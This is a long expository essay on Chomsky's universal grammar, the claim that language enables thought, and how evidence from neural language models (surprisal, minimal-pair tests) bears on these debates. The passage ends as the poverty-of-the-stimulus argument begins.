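# Chomsky's universal grammar, the claim that language enables thought, and the evidence from AI language models

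## Three separate claims about language, and the background they need

Noam Chomsky (born 1928), the American linguist who founded generative linguistics, holds that humans have an inborn faculty for language that no other species shares, and that they use it mainly to build thoughts, with communication secondary. Empiricists answer that general learning, use and cultural transmission are enough to explain language. Many neuroscientists have a different complaint, which is that thinking does not depend on language in the first place. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have given all of them something new to argue about, because the models pick up grammar from text although nobody builds a grammar into them. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, describe one camp that dismisses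 the models as irrelevant to human language, and another that dismisses linguistic theory because it did nothing for the engineers who built them. (They think both camps are wrong.)

### Three claims that people run together

Some of the disagreement is really about which of these claims is under discussion:

- Humans have an innate endowment, specific to language, that determines which languages they can acquire. Chomsky's name for it is universal grammar (UG).
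- All human languages share a common structure. This is linguistic universalism. Chomsky explains the common structure by UG, and other people explain it in other ways.
- Language makes human thought possible, or at least makes some of it possible or better. This is the language-for-thought hypothesis.

The word "universal" causes a good part of the confusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* describes his view as being that language is "an innate and universal human property". Here "universal" applies to people, meaning that every normally developing person acquires a language. A reader can easily take it to mean that all languages share the same underlying structure, which is a different claim and needs a very different kind of evidence.

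One of these claims can hold while another fails. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts an innate language faculty but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011), holds that natural selection produced it for communication. People with such a faculty could do all their thinking in some other medium and use language only to tell each other the results.

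Shared structure does not require an innate grammar. The same encyclopedia describes "emergentists", who explain the structure of languages by general cognition and the needs of communication. One of them, Brian MacWhinney, tries to derive phrase structure from the way conversation helps people keep track of information and switch perspective. If his account is right, languages resemble one another because conversation places similar demands on people everywhere.

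An innate faculty could also exist without languages sharing much structure. It might be a powerful device for working out grammars from sentences, one that would accept almost any grammar. UG in that form would still limit what humans can acquire, but perhaps so loosely that actual languages had little of interest in common. Language could enable some thought even without UG or universals. Suppose that children learn language entirely by general-purpose learning, and that languages vary without limit. Number words might still let a shepherd think that exactly 37 sheep are missing, a thought the shepherd could not have had without them.

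Chomsky has a reason for connecting the claims that these cases separate. Futrell and Mahowald explain that generative linguists want UG to solve two problems, how children learn a language from inadequate data and why human languages are the way they are. A single solution to both is attractive if it works. It also means that refuting one claim weakens the case for the others without refuting them.

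### Skinner and the review of 1959

Chomsky formed his view in opposition to behaviourism, the programme in psychology that explains behaviour by observable stimuli and rewards. B. F. Skinner, its best-known figure, put rats in a box where pressing a bar released a food pellet. After a rat received a pellet, it pressed the bar more often, and Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he extended this account to speech, arguing that what people say depends on the stimuli in front of them and their history of reinforcement, and that the speaker contributes little.

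Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, objected first to Skinner's vocabulary. "Stimulus" and "reinforcement" have a fairly clear sense in the bar-pressing experiment, but the theory covers almost no speech if the words keep that sense, and it stops explaining anything if they are used more loosely. Skinner's example was a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", supposedly under the control of subtle properties of the picture. But the viewer might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low. Skinner would then have to name some other property as the stimulus, and he could do so only after hearing the remark, so the theory could not predict it. "Reinforcement" has a similar problem, since Skinner allowed a writer to be reinforced by readers who live centuries later.

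The review also cites evidence that learning can happen without reward. Once food was placed in a maze, rats that had explored it without food made far fewer errors than rats new to it. A young child of immigrants may learn the local language perfectly from other children in the street, while the child's highly motivated parents never quite manage it. Anyone who reads a newspaper understands sentences unlike any they have met before. Chomsky concluded that people must have an internal grammar that generates sentences, and that the speed with which all normal children acquire one suggests that humans are "somehow specially designed to do this".

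Chomsky's review is more cautious about innateness than its reputation suggests. He wrote that the child's special abilities might be largely innate, or might develop through learning or maturation, and that no known evidence or argument settled how much the environment and the organism each contribute. In his 1967 preface he went further, extending his criticism from behaviourism to "empiricist" accounts of the mind in general. The review does not support this broader criticism well enough, because an argument against learning by reward does not obviously apply to a learner that gets no rewards and only tries to predict what comes next.

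Skinner did not reply. In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* page, he recalls receiving a 55-page typescript in 1958 from someone he had never heard of. He says he read half a dozen pages, decided that it missed the point of his book, and stopped.

### Hierarchical structure

The internal grammar that Chomsky had in mind does more than string words together. It groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. Brackets can show the grouping:

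((The keys (to the cabinet)) (are (on the table)))

The words "to the cabinet" form a phrase inside the larger phrase "the keys to the cabinet", and that larger phrase is the subject. The verb is plural because "keys" is the main noun of the subject, although the singular "cabinet" stands right beside the verb. Linguists call this property of rules, that they refer to phrases and not to positions in the string, structure dependence. (Chomsky now derives the nesting itself from one operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set and can apply again to the result.)

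Ambiguity also shows that words are grouped into phrases. *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (Portelance and Jasbi, 2025) uses the example "pancakes or bacon and eggs". Grouped as "pancakes or (bacon and eggs)", it means a choice between pancakes alone and bacon with eggs. Grouped as "(pancakes or bacon) and eggs", it means that eggs are included either way. The words and their order are identical, so a grammar that only adds one word after another has the same description for both meanings and can't capture the difference that English speakers hear.

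### Competence and performance

A theory of grammar needs a way to handle speakers' mistakes. In 1965 Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real time, when distraction, drink or limited memory may interfere. Scientific American's *Chomsky's Theory of Language Learning Dead?*, a reply to critics of the distinction, gives the example of someone who types "langauge" in a hurry but still knows how to spell "language". Similarly, in speech experiments people produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" about 8% of the time. Psycholinguists attribute this error to the way working memory stores and retrieves parts of a sentence. If they are right, the rule for agreement doesn't need to be more complicated to account for it.

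The distinction is more controversial in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sentence "Vehicles that engineers who car companies trust build crash every day." Car companies trust the engineers, the engineers build the vehicles, and the vehicles crash, but hardly anyone can work this out on a first reading. The usual Chomskyan position is that the sentence is fully grammatical, as it would be with any number of further clauses embedded in the middle, and that people struggle with it because their memory is limited. Fred Karlsson searched a large body of texts in 2007 and found three levels of such embedding vanishingly rare and no genuine case of four. He saw no reason to count anything deeper than three as grammatical. Both positions fit the same facts, but they differ on how far a theory of grammar may go beyond what people actually say.

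Critics now use the distinction between competence and performance against language models. Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that people who make agreement errors have an underlying competence that is free of errors, whereas a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can draw a similar distinction inside a network, for instance between the information it stores and a decoder's success in extracting it. They add that nobody observes competence in humans either; linguists infer it from judgments and other behaviour. Their reply seems right as a point about method, but it leaves open whether the best explanation of a network's behaviour will resemble a grammar.

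### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". Counting how often each word has followed those exact words gives poor estimates, because people keep producing new sentences and even the whole web is too small to provide reliable counts. The older n-gram models therefore use only the last few words. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two.

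A neural language model replaces the counts with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn any context into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Training starts from weights that predict badly. The network receives a stretch of text and gives its probabilities for the next token. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability, and the process repeats through the corpus. Nobody labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, since the text supplies the right answers.

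Language models learn from vastly different amounts of text. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama-3-70B and a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The GPT-2 version has 124 million weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, while Llama-3-70B has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens.

Current systems go through further training stages. Microsoft AI (2026) describes pretraining its MAI-Thinking-1 model on sources that include books, academic papers, news and multilingual text, then adding a stage with more science, mathematics and code, and then using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a reward. The company keeps text generated by language models out of pretraining as far as it can, so the grammar in the pretraining data comes very largely from human writers. The reinforcement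 learning stage resembles Skinner's account of learning through reward, but GPT-2 had no such stage, so what it learned about English grammar came from prediction alone.

### Surprisal and perplexity

Researchers measure how badly a model predicted a word by its surprisal, in bits:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Take the sentence "The moon emerges", with invented probabilities:

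| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| moon | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| emerges | 1/16 | 4 bits |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole string, 1/4096. Adding the surprisals gives 12 bits, which is equivalent because 4096 is 2 to the power of 12. The mean surprisal is 4 bits per word.

Perplexity is 2 to the power of the mean surprisal, here 2⁴ = 16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely words at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the test text must not overlap with the training text, because a model trained on the test sentences will give them misleadingly high probabilities. Comparisons also need care when models divide text into different tokens, because the means are then taken over different units.

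### Minimal pairs

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and much of what makes a word predictable has nothing to do with grammar. Chomsky made the point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, and the same words backwards, which are nonsense and ungrammatical. Presumably nobody had ever said either, so he argued that any statistical model would rule both out on the same grounds.

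Neural models assign different probabilities to strings they have not seen, but these raw probabilities are not a reliable guide to grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer.

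A minimal pair removes most of this interference. It consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The experimenter compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Futrell and Mahowald present results in which GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural, and 79% of the time when it was singular. People producing the verb in sentences like these get it right 85% of the time.

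Hu and colleagues work out why the comparison is legitimate. They treat the probability of a string *s* as the product of two hidden factors, the message *m* that someone wants to express and whether the person expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m,g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

A grammatical string can still have a low probability if its message is unlikely. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly talk about one moon. When both strings in a pair convey the same message, *P*(*m*) is the same for both, so the difference in their probabilities comes mainly from the error. Errors are rare, so a model that has learned the grammar should assign a higher probability to the correct string.

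Hu and colleagues tested the consequences on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. The researchers then pooled the English sentences and compared random grammatical sentences with random ungrammatical ones. The grammatical sentence scored higher at most 75% of the time, even on the best of several scores, which corrected for length. The drop is smaller than one might have expected, but it means that no cut-off on probability separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

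Evelina Leivada and colleagues count it against the models that no probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, since people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it. Hu and colleagues reply that the probabilities should overlap if they reflect meaning as well as grammar. Their reply supports using paired sentences to test what a model has learned, but it doesn't show that a model can judge a single sentence as a person can. Asking the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical is also an imperfect test, because a model could have learned the structure of English and still fail to answer if the word "grammatical" never appeared in its training data.

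A correct choice proves more when the pair rules out shortcuts. Futrell and Mahowald note that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of English pairs that does not control for the frequency of short word sequences. The cabinet sentence is harder to solve this way, because an n-gram model would need a window of at least five words to connect "keys" with the verb. An experimenter who suspects a longer window can put more words between the two.

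## What universal grammar is

Chomsky has consistently defined UG as the theory of the language faculty's genetically determined initial state, but he has changed his mind a good deal about what that state contains. In 1965 he thought it contained a rich description of possible grammars and a procedure for choosing among them, whereas he now thinks it contains little more than one operation. Evidence against the 1965 version may not count against the current one, so each version needs its own account of what would refute it.

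### 1965: a device that chooses a grammar

In 1965 Chomsky imagined a device that takes in the sentences a child hears and returns a grammar. It would need a way to represent sounds, a way to represent the structure of sentences, a definition of the possible grammars, and a method for working out what each grammar implies about each sentence. Any finite set of sentences fits many grammars, so the device would also need an evaluation measure to rank those grammars and choose one.

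His example of an evaluation measure uses English auxiliary verbs. A speaker can say that a child reads, will read, has read, is reading, will have read, will be reading, has been reading or will have been reading. One rule covers all eight, if brackets mark the optional parts:

Auxiliary → Tense (Modal) (Perfect) (Progressive)

Writing out the eight patterns separately takes 20 symbols, and the rule with brackets takes four. A measure that scores shorter grammars higher will therefore give a higher score to one that captures the pattern. But the brackets are a choice of notation, and someone could invent another that gives an equally short rule for a language in which the four elements rotate, so that Tense comes first in one pattern and last in the next. If children find the English pattern natural and the rotating one bizarre, the measure has to reflect that. "Simple" here means whatever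 human children prefer, which linguists have to find out.

A proposal of this kind fails if the device, given ordinary input from even one human language, would not select the grammar that its speakers have. One failure is enough because a child can learn any human language. Chomsky remarked that such refutations were all too easy to find. He admitted that nobody could yet describe an innate schema detailed enough to explain acquisition, because details that helped with English tended to cause problems for other languages.

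### Principles and parameters

Around 1980 Chomsky proposed a solution to this problem. UG would contain principles that hold in every language and a limited number of parameters, which work like switches. On this view, the child's environment sets the parameters of an innate system (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

One proposed parameter is the position of the head, the word that determines what type of phrase it is in, such as the verb in a verb phrase. English speakers put the head first, as in "scolded John" and "from Tokyo". Japanese speakers put it last, as in *John-o sikar-ta* ("John scolded") and *Tokyo kara* ("Tokyo from"). A child who works out from a few sentences that verbs follow their objects can set this parameter, and then also knows where to put the equivalent of "from". Thirty independent parameters with two settings each would define 2³⁰ grammars, more than a billion,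 but the child would have to make only 30 decisions.

Another parameter concerns dropped subjects. In Italian, *Parla* ("speaks") is a complete sentence, and so is *Piove* ("rains"), where English needs an "it" that refers to nothing. Italian speakers can also put the subject after the verb, as in *È arrivato Gianni* ("has arrived Gianni"). And they can ask *Chi credi che verrà?*, the equivalent of "Who do you think that will come?", which most English speakers reject. Linguists proposed that one parameter controls all of these properties. If so, the properties should occur together across languages, and children should acquire them together.

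The parameter version of UG is probably the easiest to test, because a language with only some of the properties that a parameter groups together counts against that parameter. Persian speakers, for example, put the object before the verb but use prepositions, so a single head switch can't be right for them. Mandarin speakers drop subjects freely, although their verbs lack the endings that show who is meant, and those endings were supposed to explain why Italian speakers can drop subjects. A defender can answer by splitting the parameter, with one switch for verbs and another for prepositions. This saves the framework, but each switch then settles less of the grammar, so the child has more to learn. If every construction had its own switch, setting parameters would be the same as learning the language piece by piece.

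Children's mistakes offer some support for UG. In *Generative Grammar and the Faculty of Language*, Chomsky, Gallego and Ott cite work by Rosalind Thornton and others in which children spontaneously use constructions that their own language lacks but other languages have. The usual example is an English-speaking child who repeats the question word mid-sentence, as some German speakers do: "What do you think what pigs eat?" Chomsky and colleagues say that children do not systematically invent constructions that UG forbids. A learner without UG would presumably make errors too, so the errors are evidence for UG only if they stay within the range of existing languages and linguists defined that range before looking at the children.

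### The minimalist programme and Merge

Dozens of innate principles and parameters are a lot to ask of the genes. Chomsky (2005), in *Three Factors in Language Design*, distinguishes the genetic endowment, experience, and principles that are not specific to language, such as those of efficient computation. The minimalist programme, which he began in the 1990s, tries to move as much as possible out of the genetic endowment and into the general principles. Its boldest form, the Strong Minimalist Thesis, holds that language is an optimal solution to the demands of the systems it connects, those for thought on one side and those for speech or sign on the other. UG would then need to supply hardly anything except Merge:

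$$\text{Merge}(X,Y) = \{X,Y\}$$

X and Y can be words, or things that Merge has already built. Here is "the child will read the book":

1. Merge(the, book) = {the, book}
2. Merge(read, {the, book}) = {read, {the, book}}
3. Merge(will, {read, {the, book}}) = {will, {read, {the, book}}}
4. Merge(the, child) = {the, child}
5. Merge({the, child}, {will, {read, {the, book}}}) = {{the, child}, {will, {read, {the, book}}}}

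(Most current analyses start the subject lower down, next to "read", and move it up. The version here leaves that step out.)

Each step combines two separate objects, which linguists call external Merge. Nothing in the definition requires them to be separate, though. If Y is already a part of X, the same operation is called internal Merge, and it produces what older theories called movement. To get a question, build the same structure with "which book" in place of "the book":

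{{the, child}, {will, {read, {which, book}}}}

Now merge the whole thing with a part of itself, "will":

{will, {{the, child}, {will, {read, {which, book}}}}}

And then with another part, {which, book}:

{{which, book}, {will, {{the, child}, {will, {read, {which, book}}}}}}

"Will" and "which book" each occur twice. English speakers pronounce the highest copy and leave the lower one silent, and the result is "which book will the child read". (Linguists disagree about whether auxiliaries really move by the same operation as phrases.)

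The silent copy helps explain how speakers interpret some sentences. Chomsky and colleagues discuss a French sentence that translates as "I wonder which book about itself this law triggered the publication of." A word like "itself" must normally be lower in the sentence's structure than the phrase it refers to. Here "this law" is lower than the "itself" that people hear but higher than the silent copy after "publication of", so speakers can understand the sentence if they interpret "itself" in the copy's position.

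Sets have no order, so {the, book} and {book, the} are the same object. Chomsky and colleagues conclude that word order, including the difference between English "scolded John" and Japanese *John-o sikar-ta*, belongs to externalisation, the process of turning structures into speech or sign. If syntax has no word order, no rule of syntax can refer to it, so structure dependence follows and need not be added to UG. This argument is attractive, but it depends on the assumption that order comes in only at externalisation.

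This version would face a serious problem if the speakers of some language did not build phrases out of phrases at all, or if a community acquired, in the normal way, a rule such as "reverse the words to ask a question". A language with no embedded clauses, as one linguist reports for Pirahã in the Amazon, would not refute it, because Merge is a claim about the procedure that builds sentences. Chomsky and colleagues note that languages differ anyway in which nested constructions they use. English speakers can say "Maria's neighbor's friend's house", for example, but German speakers can't stack possessors like that. The Strong Minimalist Thesis is easier to challenge, because it fails if languages share some property that neither Merge, nor efficient computation, nor the demands of thought and speech can explain. But there is no agreed measure of efficient computation, so a defender can always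 hope that someone will find an explanation.

### How much of language is special to language?

Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch presented a version of this small UG to biologists in *Science* in 2002. They distinguished between a broad and a narrow faculty of language. The broad faculty includes everything people use for language, including memory, hearing, control of the tongue and concepts. The narrow faculty includes only what is both unique to humans and unique to language. They hypothesized that the narrow faculty contains only recursion (the capacity of a procedure to apply to its own output) and recursion's links to sound and meaning.

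Pinker and Jackendoff (2005), in *The faculty of language*, agree with Chomsky that there is an innate language faculty, but object that reducing it to recursion leaves most of it out. Speech sounds are one of their main examples. Every language has rules for combining a few dozen meaningless sounds into many thousands of words, but this system isn't recursive, since a syllable does not contain other syllables. Case endings and articles aren't recursive either, yet it is hard to see what use any of these features would be outside language.

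They also think children treat words differently from other facts. In an experiment by Diesendruck and Markson, one speaker called an unfamiliar object a "mep" while a second speaker was out of earshot. The second speaker then asked for a "jop", and children took this to mean a different object, presumably because anyone who wanted the mep would have said so. When the first speaker instead mentioned a fact about the object ("my sister gave it to me") and the second asked for one that "dogs like to play with", children did not infer that the second speaker meant a different object. Children seem to assume that everyone knows the same words but not necessarily the same facts.

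Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky (2005), in *The evolution of the language faculty*, replied that most of this was irrelevant. They wrote that the distinction between the broad and narrow faculties was a matter of terminology, and that research would have to determine what the narrow one contains. It might even be empty, if no single ingredient is special to human language and only their combination is. They said that recursion was a falsifiable hypothesis about the narrow faculty's contents, and that they had never denied that the broad faculty contains much more.

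In *The nature of the language faculty and its implications*, Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) object that the hypothesis had changed. They point out that in a single paragraph of the reply, recursion is first all of the narrow faculty, then "a significant piece" of it, and then something it contains "at a minimum". They also object to how the reply uses "unique". If any resemblance to birdsong or to general hearing disqualifies a trait, almost nothing that evolved will count as unique, since evolution works by modifying what is already there. Recursion might not count either, because people also see a suitable arrangement of small x's as pairs, pairs of pairs, squares made of those, and arrays made of the squares, with no obvious limit.

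The visual example seems weaker to me than the rest, because grouping identical things by distance is not much like combining a verb with its object. Jackendoff and Pinker are right about the hypothesis, though. "Only recursion" was a bold claim, but nearly every generative linguist already accepted "at least recursion".

### Do other animals have any of it?

Chomsky's claim that no other species has the language faculty is easier to test than most of what he says about UG. From the 1960s onwards, psychologists tried to teach language to apes. Chimpanzees can't control their voices well enough for speech, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe signs from American Sign Language, and she learned well over a hundred. Herbert Terrace, who hoped to refute Chomsky, repeated the attempt with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Nim also learned more than a hundred signs, but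 his combinations hardly got longer over the years, and the longest, of 16 signs, mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was often copying what a teacher had just signed. He concluded that Nim had not learned to make sentences.

The bonobo Kanzi did better, at least at understanding. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have heard before. He carried out about 72% correctly, against about 66% for a two-year-old girl. A listener could obey many of the requests just by knowing the words and using common sense. Robert Truswell later picked out those that asked for two things joined by "and", where the listener has to treat both nouns as one object of the verb. The girl did as well on these as on the others, but Kanzi got only about one in five right, usually because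 he dealt with only one of the two things. There were few examples, but this is how one would expect an animal to fail if it understood words and some word order but didn't group words into phrases.

Vocabulary is another large gap. Pinker and Jackendoff put an ordinary speaker's vocabulary at about 50,000 words, more than 100 times the most extravagant claims for a trained ape. (Merge does nothing to explain that difference.)

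Laboratory tests of recursion in animals have been less informative than they first seemed. Fitch and Hauser played tamarin monkeys sequences of syllables in a female voice followed by the same number in a male voice. People learned the pattern, but the monkeys did not. Pinker and Jackendoff point out that people could do this by counting the syllables in each voice, without any nesting. *On recursion* accepts a similar limit, describing the experiment as a test of computational power and not of the defining properties of recursion.

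In 2025, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported in *Science* on 700 recordings of wild bonobo calls. They noted the context of each recording using a list of about 300 features. They used the statistics of these contexts to estimate what each call means, then tested whether the meaning of a two-call combination depends on the meanings of its parts. It did for four combinations. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer", which means someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who dances.

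Some researchers had thought that no animal could do this, and the study is good evidence that they were wrong. It isn't yet evidence of Merge in Chomsky's sense, because Merge has to apply to its own results, and a pair of calls shows only that bonobos can combine two things. Evidence of Merge would be a sequence of three calls whose meaning depends on which two belong together, as in "pancakes or bacon and eggs". Bolhuis, Beckers and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The slings and arrows of comparative linguistics* that there is no reason in principle why other species could not have evolved the machinery for unbounded hierarchical structure, but that there was no evidence any had, and the bonobo study doesn't change that.

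A 2026 study by Yngwie Nielsen and Morten Christiansen, covered by SciTechDaily, presents evidence that people represent some sequences of words without hierarchical structure. If ordinary speech relies heavily on these flat sequences, the gap between human language and animal communication may be smaller than generative linguists suppose. However, people could well store flat sequences and also build nested phrases, and only the nested phrases are in dispute here.

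### Could one mutation have done it?

If humans have Merge and other apes don't, it must have appeared in the last few million years. Robert Berwick and Chomsky proposed that it arose in one individual and later spread through a group. They argue that Merge could not have evolved gradually, because an operation either can apply to its own output without limit or it can't. The first person with Merge would have had nobody to talk to, but on Chomsky's view that person could already think better, and externalisation came later.

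Chomsky and colleagues also use this scenario to constrain theories of UG. They require any such theory to be evolvable, and they take this to mean that whatever UG contains must plausibly have emerged in a "unique and relatively sudden event". This requirement rules out a UG with forty parameters but allows Merge.

Bart de Boer, Bill Thompson, Andrea Ravignani and Cedric Boeckx worked out the population genetics in 2020. A new mutation begins in one person, and even a useful one usually dies out by chance. In the standard approximation, a mutation that increases its carriers' reproductive success by a small fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone. A 1% advantage gives it roughly a 2% chance, and a 10% advantage a little under 20%. So far this favours the big mutation. But mutations with large benefits are much rarer than mutations with small ones, and the probability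 of the whole story is the product:

$$P(\text{occurs and spreads}) = P(\text{occurs}) \times P(\text{spreads} \mid \text{occurs})$$

Once it occurs, the 10% mutation is about nine times as likely to spread as the 1% mutation. But if it occurred a thousand times less often (an invented figure), it would be about a hundred times less likely to both occur and spread. De Boer and colleagues found that the most probable route to a large change is a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

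Berwick and Chomsky can reply that averages over possible mutations don't matter if Merge is indivisible, because the gradual route would then not exist. That is fair, but it makes the single mutation a consequence of the theory of Merge, so it can no longer serve as independent evidence for keeping UG small. It is also far from clear that an operation that takes one line to define must take only one mutation to build, because the brain needs, among other things, a way to store the intermediate results.

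Jackendoff and Pinker prefer a gradual story in which words came before syntax. People who could only string words together would already communicate much better than other apes, as pidgin speakers do now, and phrase structure would then have made their messages clearer. They think it makes little sense for syntax to have come first, because it would have had nothing to combine. Fitch and colleagues regard such stories as untestable, because language leaves no fossils and no other species has it. That is a fair objection to the details, but it also applies to the lone-mutant story. Chomsky and colleagues acknowledge that their own scenario is speculation and call the origin of words "a deep mystery".

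### Has universal grammar shrunk until it predicts nothing?

*The language faculty that wasn't* describes the history of UG as a retreat. Proponents first claimed that the language faculty contained a detailed plan for every human language. They then claimed that the plan followed from deeper constraints, which nobody had quite specified, and after 2002 they were left with perhaps only recursion. According to the paper, the natural next step is to give up what remains.

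A defender can say that replacing forty principles with one is a success, not a failure, since scientists usually welcome that kind of simplification. Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, adds that hardly any working syntactician now believes in an innate template of rules, and that the modern claim is an innate capacity for recursion, which lets hierarchical structures emerge as the child learns a language. Showing that children need no ready-made tree structures would therefore not contradict minimalism.

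That reply protects UG by giving up much of what made it interesting. In 1965 UG was supposed to explain how a child arrives at one particular grammar from limited data. A capacity for recursion can't explain this alone. Pinker and Jackendoff observe that recursive systems include programming languages, mathematical notation and the set of all palindromes, and that human languages are a tiny and well-defined part of that collection. Minimalists explain why children end up in that part by appealing to efficient computation and to the systems of thought and speech, so the predictions now have to come from those.

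Generative linguists themselves disagree about whether their theories are precise enough to test. Chesi (2025) argues that a theory can't easily describe languages or explain their acquisition unless its principles are precise enough to challenge empirically, and wants linguists to agree on a standard set of crucial data for testing theories. Ramchand answers that the charge of vagueness is aimed at minimalism, and that other branches of generative grammar have been strictly formalised for decades. Stabler (2025), in *Rejecting a pessimistic assessment and instrumentalist prescription for linguistic theory*, thinks the disagreements look worse than they are, since formal studies show that rival generative theories have a lot in common. If Stabler is right, there is a definite body of claims about grammars to test, but how much of grammar is innate would still be an open question.

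### Gibson's case for a grammar without phrases

Ted Gibson, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks the whole approach began with an unnecessarily complicated idea of syntax. In *Dependency syntax as the simplest theory of grammar* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), he argues that the syntax of a language is just a set of rules about which words depend on which. In "Mary eats an apple", "eats" is the root, "Mary" and "apple" depend on "eats", and "an" depends on "apple". The structure consists only of these words and their dependencies. Merge would add three sets to the four words: {an, apple}, {eats, {an, apple}} and {Mary, {eats, {an, apple}}}. In general, Merge needs *n* − 1 additional objects to build a sentence of *n* words, while a dependency grammar needs none.

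Gibson's theory has no movement either. In MIT News' *A simpler way to understand syntax*, he explains that some words have two versions with different dependencies, so the "will" of a question is related to the "will" of a statement but has not moved. Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, cites auxiliaries that exist in only one of the two forms. A familiar example is "Aren't I late?", which has no counterpart "I aren't late" in standard English. This is awkward for theories that derive the question by moving a word out of the statement.

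His other evidence comes from memory. People find sentences harder to produce and understand when words that depend on each other are far apart, and languages seem to order their words to keep them close. He can therefore explain head direction without a parameter. In longer sentences, linked words tend to be closer together when verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, or when both orders are reversed, than when the two are mixed. Unlike an innate switch, this account leads us to expect exceptions, and Gibson argues in his book that head directions need not match when the dependent element is very short.

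The obvious objection to dependency grammar is that people seem to use phrases. In "Mary ate an apple and John did so too", the words "did so" stand for "ate an apple", a unit that includes the verb and its object but not the subject. Merge builds that unit, whereas a dependency tree has only "ate" with all its dependents, including Mary. Gibson answers that such tests reveal units of meaning, which syntax needn't contain. Timothy Osborne's *In defense of the simplicity and accuracy of dependency syntax* makes a related case, arguing against four critics that dependency grammar fits the results of such tests better than phrase structure does.

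Fujita published a reply to Gibson in the same journal in 2026, and Gibson kept his original conclusion in his response. LiLaCom's *A Brief Informal Comment upon Gibson(2026)* (2026), a blog post that followed the exchange, makes two criticisms of Gibson's paper that seem to me worth taking seriously. It says that Gibson mostly criticizes the phrase-structure rules and transformations of early generative grammar, which generative linguists dropped long ago, and that he offers no way to measure simplicity.

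Whether dependency grammar or minimalist grammar is simpler depends on what one counts. Dependency grammar has fewer objects in each sentence. Minimalist grammar uses a single operation, Merge, for all languages, while dependency grammar needs a list of rules for each one. But minimalists also have to put a lot of information about each language into its words. Nefdt and Baggio (2024), in *Notational Variants and Cognition*, report that many linguists regard the two kinds of grammar as different notations for the same thing, and suggest that evidence about cognition could distinguish them. Gibson's findings about distance and memory are evidence of this kind, and they are more persuasive than the count of objects.

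If Gibson is right, Merge would be the wrong description of what humans have, and the usual argument from movement to innateness would lose its premise. But dependency trees are still hierarchical, and they link "keys" directly to "are" in the cabinet sentence. A child who learns such a grammar must still come to look for links between words rather than positions in a string. Gibson's theory of syntax does not by itself settle whether that tendency is innate, or whether it is specific to language.

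## The poverty of the stimulus argument

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is the main argument that children are born with a tendency towards structure-dependent rules. Chomsky introduced the name in 1980, though he had used the reasoning since the 1960s. He argues that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from the sentences they hear, so that knowledge must come from the children themselves.

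Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, complain that hardly anyone who relies on the argument states it. They count thirteen separate observations that writers mix as they please: children learn fast, nobody rewards them for good grammar, the adults around them make slips of the tongue, and so on. The version below follows Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, except in its conclusion:

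1. A child has to pick one grammar from a space of possible grammars, *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on.
2. The child hears a finite number of sentences, and several of these grammars fit all of them.
3. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the same grammar, *h*₀.
4. Therefore something besides the input makes children prefer *h*₀. In other words, they have an inductive bias.

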